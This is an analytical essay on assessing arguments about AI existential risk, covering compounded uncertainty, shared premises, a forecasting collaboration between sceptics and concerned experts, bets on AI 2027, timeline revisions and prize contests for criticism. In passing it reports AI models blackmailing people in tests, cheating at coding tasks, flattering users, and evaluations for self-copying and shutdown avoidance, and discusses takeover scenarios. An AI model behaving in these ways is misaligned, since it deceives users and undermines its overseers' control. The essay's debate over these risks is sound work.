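To estimate how often arguments are unsound, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. One study of a large medical database found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. No one knows how well these figures for medicine apply to forecasts about AI.

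A better estimate, they suggest, comes from considering separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to an error in calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

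Errors in calculation are common even when people try hard to avoid them. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, but still think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

In arguments about AI, the calculation is often both the easiest part for a judge to check and the part that was least in doubt. Suppose you give the theory a 60% chance of being adequate, the model a 60% chance if the theory is, and the calculation a 99% chance of being correct. The argument has a 35.6% chance of being sound, and confirming every sum would raise this only to 36%. Finding a mistake would matter more, but usually someone can correct the sum and carry on, as the AI 2027 forecasters did. There is no comparable way to correct an argument that depends on a doubtful theory,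 such as the theory that advanced agents will maximise expected utility.

### How small doubts add up

Even if nobody finds an error in a valid argument, its conclusion can be much less certain than any of its premises. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. Adams and Levine state this upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, meaning the probability that it is false, as a theorem.

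*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) illustrates this with a matchbox. If the box is 1 unit long and you lay broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 along it, they must overlap by at least 0.7. Similarly, if two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

If six premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.6, so the conclusion's probability is at least 0.4. It is exactly 0.4 if no two premises ever fail together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them fails. If the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53, which is also the probability of the conclusion if it cannot be true without all six. If the premises always fail together, the chance that all six are true is 0.9.

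A valid argument with many premises can have a false conclusion even when each premise is very likely to be true. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% likely to be true, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these statements entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

This is a practical problem for AI companies that write safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a general method for building them, recommends multiplying the confidence in each claim if the claims are independent, and otherwise adding up the doubts to get a cautious upper limit on the total doubt. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident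 in the result, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each of seven components. They doubted that anyone could reach that level for judgements about the future.

Many mild doubts can matter more than one proved flaw. Suppose an argument needs six independent premises, each 90% likely, so its conclusion is 53% likely. One critic proves that a source was misread, which lowers one premise to 80% and the conclusion to 47%. A second critic offers reasons, but no proof, for lowering every premise to 85%, which would lower the conclusion to 38%. A judge could confirm only the first critic's point, although the second critic's would matter more if it were right.

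Small doubts about survival also add up. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* gives the example of someone who knows nothing particular about any year in the next century and assumes a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each. Over 100 years, that gives a 63% chance of catastrophe. The essay responds to a philosophy blogger who had put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages: 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. One of its objections is that the stages leave out other routes to disaster. The blogger had in fact given a separate estimate of 8% for people misusing AI, about three times the total for misalignment. By comparison, raising the first stage from 90% to 100% would lift the 2.6% only to 2.9%.

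### When is an error material?

An error is material if correcting it changes the conclusion, or its probability, by more than a stated amount, so the conclusion has to be specified first. For example, the 2.6% estimate leaves out misuse. That omission is material if the estimate is meant to cover the total risk from AI, but not if it covers only the risk from misaligned AI.

Zoellner's essay contains a small miscalculation. It treats all the weak arguments for doom together as one bit of evidence and says this would raise a probability of 13% to 30%. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so odds of 13 to 87 become 26 to 87, which is a probability of 23%. The error of seven percentage points is material if the threshold is five, but not if it is ten. The correction slightly strengthens Zoellner's point that these arguments should not change anyone's estimate very much.

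Whether a flaw changes the conclusion much can depend on whether the change in risk is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways in which humanity might survive: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, humanity bans further progress, powerful AI systems have goals that let people live, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25% risk of disaster. Someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. If correcting a flaw halves the chance that the fourth fails, both totals halve, but the first falls by more than three percentage points and the second by only 0.005. Whether either change matters depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues point out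 that an extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the outcome is a billion deaths, but not when it is a house fire.

A judge can measure how much a flaw changes an argument's own result by correcting the error, leaving everything else alone and recalculating. But the effect on someone's overall belief depends on P(X | not A), which differs from person to person. In the earlier table, the same proof lowered one reader's probability by 32 points and another's by 8.

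### Separate supports or one shared premise?

If several independent arguments support a conclusion, refuting one of them may weaken it only slightly. For example, a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the machine produced would evaporate, as several physical theories predict. It added that even if they did not, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake about evaporation would not affect the evidence from the stars.

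Jonah Sinick (2013), in *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong argument*, recommends relying on many weak arguments when a question lacks clear evidence. Sinick had previously looked for one strong argument for or against working on AI risk, and kept changing position as new evidence came in. Sinick's example of the alternative is six reasons to think that a quantitative degree raises earnings. If each reason has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is only about 1.5%. But some objections applied to more than one reason, so Sinick claimed only about 90% confidence in the conclusion.

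Sinick also described how this method can go wrong. An investor might like a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good and impressive people are joining. A bubble could explain all four observations, so the investor may have much less evidence than it seems.

People who argue about AI risk disagree about whether the case for it rests on many independent reasons or on one. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false*, defends the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Kendiukhov argues that the claim would survive even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity has to solve many hard, independent problems under time pressure. Zoellner, however, thinks most of the weak arguments rephrase the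 single thought that AI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so AI could kill everyone. Ten such arguments, each supplying one bit of evidence, would raise Zoellner's 13% to more than 99% if they were independent, but only to 23% if they counted as one.

Kendiukhov's figure of 95% seems too high. Suppose humanity faces 20 independent problems and has an 80% chance of solving each. The chance of solving all 20 is about 1%, which would make the book's title nearly right. If critics showed that 19 of the problems were not real, the chance of survival would be 80%. The title would still be nearly right only if the remaining problem were almost impossible to solve. But Kendiukhov is right to ask critics to explain why a bad argument in the book should count against its conclusion.

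AI Impacts warns in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that the arguments on its list often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. In a LessWrong discussion of the list, one participant gave this as a reason not to ask readers how much each argument should multiply their odds. Five of the ten arguments illustrate the overlap.

| Argument | What would make the outcome bad |
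|---|---|
| Capable AI agents with goals that conflict with ours gain power. | The agents' goals |
| AI systems become better at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them. | The loss of human control |
| Events move too fast for people to make real choices. | The loss of human control |
| AI helps more people develop dangerous technologies sooner. | What those technologies can do |
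| AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic. | What those people want |

If someone showed that a future outside human control would probably go well, the second and third arguments would both fail, but the fourth and fifth would be unaffected. All five assume that AI will become much more powerful, so a lasting halt in AI progress would weaken them all.

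It can matter a lot whether arguments have separate or shared support. Suppose four arguments each have a 40% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 87%, and refuting one lowers this to 78%. Now suppose all four depend on a shared premise that is 50% likely to be true, and that if it is true, each argument independently has an 80% chance of being sound. Each argument still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is sound is only about 50%. Refuting one argument through a flaw of its own barely changes that figure, while refuting the shared premise reduces it to zero.

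*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the routes to disaster are separate. It distinguishes misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition to deploy AI, which need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. But these can interact, as when competition leads a company to skip the tests that would have revealed a misaligned system. Cappelen and colleagues describe the main challenges to their four routes to survival as structurally independent, but later point out that a strategic conflict between AI systems and people would make the systems harder to align and control. Proving that there would be no such conflict would therefore improve the odds at two stages of their calculation.

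Critics also have trouble knowing which argument to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, and they choose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. A defender who believes in several independent arguments can fairly answer a refutation of one by pointing to the others. To make that answer testable, the defender would have to list those arguments in advance and state which premises they share.

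## Why are disputes over premises so hard to settle?

After a defender has listed the arguments and their shared premises, people can still disagree about whether those premises are true. Some of these disagreements end when a particular date passes, but others can last for decades between people who know the same facts. The table sorts premises into four kinds by what could end a dispute about them.

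| Kind of premise | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | A company will have a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. | Waiting |
| Claim about systems that nobody has built | An AI able to defeat humanity would have goals that its developers never intended. | Building one; experiments on weaker systems give partial evidence |
| Conceptual or ethical claim | It would be a tragedy if wiser beings replaced us. | No observation |
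| Starting probability | Before we look at the details, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%. | No single observation, though enough evidence can make it matter less |

Two sides can settle a dated prediction by waiting, as long as they have agreed on what would count as the event. Building a system would settle a claim about how it behaves, but if the pessimists are right, the experiment could cause a catastrophe. Researchers can test weaker systems first, but people then disagree about whether the results apply to stronger ones.

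Disputes about starting probabilities often turn into disputes about the burden of proof, the rule for who has to produce evidence and which view stands if nobody does. A criminal court presumes that defendants are innocent, but a medicines regulator does not presume that new drugs are safe. Both rules make sense given the harm each kind of mistake would do. So two people could agree on all the evidence about AI and still disagree about whether the worried or the reassuring side has to prove its case.

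### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited two groups of 11 people whose estimates of the risk were far apart. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group was made up of such experts, all recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not show how much experts disagree in general.

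The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The table gives the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
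| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Here an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

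The two groups hardly changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them gave a reason unrelated to the discussion, that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the estimates changed so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two groups nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and they weren't far apart on the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about what would happen soon after powerful AI arrived. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain hard and that society would respond better to the danger. They also expected AI to take much longer to get far ahead of people at everything.

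Some of the remaining difference may come from how forecasters define "displaced". One reader of the results asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people relied on AI advisers that faithfully represented their interests, or if people gradually turned themselves into AIs. Two forecasters who expected the same future could answer those questions differently and so give different years.

### Why a good question closes so little of the gap

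The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 that would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

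Two people can expect new evidence to leave them, on average, as far apart as they are now. Suppose Priya puts the risk at 25% and Tom puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If testers find them, Priya will go up to 45% and Tom to 3%, a gap of 42 points. If they don't, Priya will go down to 20% and Tom to 0.5%, a gap of 19.5 points. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average gap is 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5 = 24 points, the same as the gap today.

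Two people can expect the answer to a question to narrow their disagreement only if they differ on how likely each answer is, because nobody can expect, on average, to change their own mind in a particular direction. People who expect much the same events before 2030 will therefore find few good cruxes among those events, even if one of them is much more worried about 2100.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The economic effects of AI over the next few years, a popular topic in public debate, would do little to change either group's views. Both groups would be influenced more by whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute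 thinks this is probably because, when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have not done much better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

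### Where people start

The two groups had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

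People who start with very different estimates of the risk can still disagree widely after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, and both learn something that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each person's odds rise tenfold, which moves the first to about 1% and the second to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76. Bringing the first person up to 25% would take evidence about 333 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, and that same evidence would move the second person from 25% to above 99%.

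Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational agents cannot keep disagreeing. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, they must start with identical probabilities and know each other's final probabilities. They must also know that they are all rational, know that the others know it, and so on. The theorem does not apply to these two groups because they disagreed about the starting probabilities.

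Some critics object to giving a single probability of AI catastrophe. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* compares the situation to rolling a die when you know only that one side has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how sure you can be of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but if they ask how likely a star could be, 4/6 is. A single figure would hide that most of the uncertainty comes from not having seen the die. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and argues that a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity is not really a claim about the world, unlike estimates that people can compare with outcomes over time.

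The second objection seems too strong. Anyone who decides whether to build a risky system acts as if the risk were above or below some level, even if they never write down a number. But the star example is a good reason to ask people for a range, and to ask what would raise or lower their estimate within it.

A large gap between probability estimates can also matter less for decisions than one would expect. One sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. Others in that group called 1% a high risk.

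### Checking the forecasters

The collaboration followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had also asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and found large disagreements. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the views on AI that guided its grants. In the collaboration, neither side persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates much.

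Some of the tournament's questions were about the near future, so people could later compare the forecasts with events. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up in September 2025, which found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that did happen. Events with a 9.7% probability do happen, and a single faster trend could have caused several of the surprises, so these are not many independent failures. But other evidence points the same way. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were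 too optimistic, and only slightly.

It is hard to know what to conclude about catastrophe from these mistakes. The sceptics in the collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, so rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't contradict their low estimate of the risk. It does count against their expectation of slow change, and against the year 2450. A sceptic who kept the 30% chance of a very bad outcome but moved most of it into this century would be close to the concerned group. Another might expect powerful AI sooner and still think that people would keep control of it. The institute has asked how much a group's being right about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100, but has no answer yet.

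### Putting money on a premise

A bet can turn a vague disagreement into a dated prediction. Both sides have to agree on what counts as the event, when they will check, and who will decide. After publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against it and confirmed two bets in the following weeks.

Diego Basch bet the forecasters $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. The even odds show that Basch thought the milestone less than 50% likely by then and the forecasters thought it more than 50% likely, but not how confident either side was.

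The other bet, with Jan Kulveit, shows more about his confidence. Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Kokotajlo. He will pay $800 in April 2028 if AI 2027 is at least as accurate, and receive $100 if it isn't. At 8 to 1, he makes money on average only if his chance of losing is below 1 in 9. The writer who announced the bet thought Kokotajlo was practically giving money away, so the team disagreed among themselves too. The terms are looser than Basch's, because each scenario can be accurate about different things. The judges will come from a list of three people and the three best AIs at the time.

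The forecasters complained that most of the other offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten bets that all depend on that question reveal little more than one. The forecasters asked instead for conditional bets, such as "if there is an intelligence explosion in those years, X will happen", with all stakes returned if there isn't one. Such a bet tests a later premise without mixing in doubts about an earlier one, as Carlsmith's conditional probabilities do.

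Someone who bet on the catastrophe itself and won could never collect. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, while Paul thinks there is no chance. Paul gives Lena $100 now, and if they are both alive in ten years, she pays him back a larger sum. At 5% interest his $100 would have grown to $163, so he wants at least that much. Lena thinks there is only a 60% chance she will have to pay, so she could promise up to $271 and still think she had the better deal. They might settle on $200.

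Such a bet works badly for smaller risks. If Lena's estimate were 5%, she could offer to repay no more than $171. That is close to the repayment on an ordinary loan, and the chance that she would forget or refuse to pay could easily matter more than the risk from AI. Bets on earlier events avoid this problem but test only part of the argument. For example, in the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply.

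### A date that kept moving

A lot of evidence has come in since 2025 on one premise, the arrival of automated AI research. Even when AI 2027 came out, 2027 was not its team's median date for an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and other members of the team expected it later still. They kept 2027 because they thought it was about the most likely single year, which is possible even if most of the probability lies in later years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland added that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

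The forecasts then moved later, partly because of the corrections to their model, and earlier again in 2026.

| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
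| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is more advanced, enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The rows therefore concern three different events, and the table understates how far the last forecast moved. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the others thought it less likely.

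Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and later revised this to about 75%. Their least accurate prediction was about public concern over AI, which had not risen on the survey they had chosen. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

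In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting method to depend less on the disputed growth curve for time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that this factor minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The factor minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

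People also disagree about the current speed-up, but this affects the forecast less. Anthropic staff estimated a factor of about 4 in a survey, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment. The forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate it, and METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, a current factor of 4 gives a date in September 2027 and a factor of 1.2 gives one in May 2029, a difference of less than two years. But both dates assume a steady doubling time, which is itself a disputed premise.

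METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, and stressed how uncertain this was. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the detailed evidence.

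In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took these figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits the arithmetic, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If METR is right, progress is accelerating five months earlier than in AI 2027. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

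This is how a dispute over a premise with a date attached ought to go. The forecasters recorded what they expected, and they changed their minds when the evidence surprised them. But much still depends on judgement. With METR's lowest figure of 1.1, the same 80% would imply a speed-up of only 1.08, and with its highest, about 2.5. One of the new estimates comes from running the old model and keeping only the simulated futures that match the observed acceleration. Those futures were very unlikely under that model, and a model that was wrong about the last few months may be wrong about what follows. The forecasters admit that they could not reach strong conclusions about why it was wrong, although several simpler methods also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

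Others also changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remained sceptical.

Waiting may not settle the question cleanly. Since August, the forecasts have applied only if AI progresses as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will know whether one would have appeared without the slowdown. The bet with Basch has no such condition, so he could win because of a slowdown even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

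### Are arguments for doom unfalsifiable?

An early arrival date does not show that the AI will be dangerous. Critics say the most worried people have never offered a way to test the claim that it will be. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a theory of how training shapes AI systems should also predict something about today's systems, because nobody can test predictions about future superintelligence in time. They do not demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

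Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory seems compatible with any observation. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally discount the friendliness of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

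A calculation shows that both sides have a point. Suppose you are undecided between two theories. Under the first, powerful AI systems will turn against people, but you think there is a 95% chance that today's weaker systems would seem well behaved. Under the second, AI will stay friendly, and you put that chance at 99%. Seeing good behaviour lowers your probability for the first theory only from 50% to 49%, while catching a system plotting would raise it to 83%. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence against the first theory, but not much. Barnett and colleagues would say that 95% is far too high, because if the theory were true we should expect plotting already. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. answers that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

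Yudkowsky and Soares cite present behaviour, such as models that blackmail people in tests, cheat at coding tasks or flatter their users excessively, as evidence of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues call it distinctly human. But people do nearly all of these things and much else, so "AI has human-like drives" also rules out very little. S.K. points to odder behaviour, such as a version of ChatGPT that became fixated on spirals, and adds that human drives would not be reassuring, given what some human societies have done. When all sides can explain the same behaviour afterwards, it is poor evidence for any of them. They would learn more by writing down in advance what they expect the next generation of models to do.

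Some defenders reply that logical arguments count as evidence too. They argue that if a behaviour would make sense only for a very capable system, we should expect not to see it in weaker ones. Others say that a theory can be tested only against a particular rival. Two doctors might agree that a patient's fever will rise for three days, but one then expects recovery and the other expects death. If the fever rises, that refutes a third doctor who expected it to fall at once, but it doesn't show which of the first two is right. Similarly, people who warned of powerful AI agents made predictions that could be tested against the view that such agents were impossible, but not against the view of optimists who also expected them.

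The same charge applies to confident reassurance. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way cars and planes were made safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems. They cite the GPT models, which became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But S.K. points out that in AI 2027 the company also improves its models version by version, and the early ones behave well. Both views predict success until some AI is strong enough to win a conflict. If developers fixed a serious failure, an optimist could count that as the method working. So optimists should also say which failures, short of a catastrophe, would count against their view.

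Barnett and colleagues expect useful warnings because they see a wide range between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. They compare an AI in that range to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not conquer the world. People could still see and correct problems with such an AI, they argue. Yudkowsky and Soares think that whatever people learn from these systems may fail on the first one able to take over. Experiments could narrow this dispute by testing whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, but they could not show what would happen with the first AI able to take over.

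The charge also fits some pessimists better than others. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration will be less worried if testers have found no dangerous abilities by 2030, so their view is open to evidence. Someone who is 99% sure of doom but predicts nothing unusual beforehand is in a weaker position, because a theory good enough to justify such confidence should have other checkable consequences.

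A claim may be true even if nobody can test it. S.K. argues that if superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, nobody should build it until the chance of killing everyone is negligible. Barnett and colleagues want evidence before they accept that the danger is extreme, while S.K. wants evidence of safety before anyone builds superintelligence.

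## What did sponsors get when they paid for criticism?

Grant-makers that spend large sums on AI safety have to act on disputed premises like these. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, a charity that gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, are both grant-makers that have offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds. The AI 2027 forecasters and Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, have made smaller offers.

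Some psychologists have tried the narrower approach of paying people to find mistakes in published research. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, does this for well-known papers, and the psychologist Ruben Arslan does it for his own.

| Scheme | What the money was for | Who judged | Sums offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | Changing the fund's probabilities about AI | The fund, with a panel of superforecasters as a check | $15,000 to $1.5 million | FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed |
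| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Changing judges' beliefs about AI, or clarifying the concepts | Its own staff and contractors | Six prizes, $225,000 in all | 135 entries; the judges' views moved little |
| AI 2027, from 2025 | Errors, changed minds and alternative scenarios | The forecasters | $100, at least $250, and $2,500 | titotal received $500; the forecasters corrected several mistakes |
| Palisade Research | The best evidence for and against 21 beliefs | Palisade | $20 an item, with some $50 bonuses | No comments under the forum post |
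| ERROR, from 2024 | Errors in highly cited psychology papers | ERROR, after an expert's review | Up to 1,000 Swiss francs, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 | Four reviews by July 2025, one with a major error |
| Arslan, from 2018 | Errors in his own papers | Arslan | A beer to €400 | One payment of €10 on his list |

### Moving a funder's probability

The Future Fund announced its competition in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his probabilities for three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that could do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a stated threshold, and $1.5 million for one that moved either of the first two much further.

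| Statement | Beckstead's figure | Worth $500,000 | Worth $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people will lose control of it and humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The thresholds required weaker evidence from sceptics than from pessimists for the same money. Moving a careful reader from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the danger is unreal as if it is real. Moving the same reader to 35% takes evidence about 3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is unreal. For the $1.5 million prize, the corresponding ratios were about 6 and 17. If the fund believed its 15% estimate, it could not have expected more than a 20% chance of ending up above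 75%, because 20% of 75% is already 15%.

Nobody outside the fund could check whether an essay had earned a prize, because that depended on what the fund's staff believed. Beckstead described his figures as odds at which he would be about equally willing to bet either way. If an essay had moved his estimate from 15% to 8%, only he could have known that it was one percentage point short of the threshold for the $500,000 prize. The fund could pay for smaller shifts at its discretion.

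The fund was also asking people to prove that one of its main priorities was a mistake, which gave it an incentive not to award a large prize and so admit the mistake publicly. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would judge them fairly. So the company Good Judgment was to select a panel of superforecasters to independently read some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. The panel could not have checked the answers either, but it would have had less reason to protect the fund's views.

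Some prizes did not require changing anyone's probability. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on one of the three questions and another $200,000 for a standard critique of the fund's position, so someone who agreed with Beckstead could also win. It promised at least six prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total. But it did not promise to read every entry, and planned to rely partly on people it trusted to tell it which ones deserved attention, so an unknown critic with a good argument would have needed to get noticed first.

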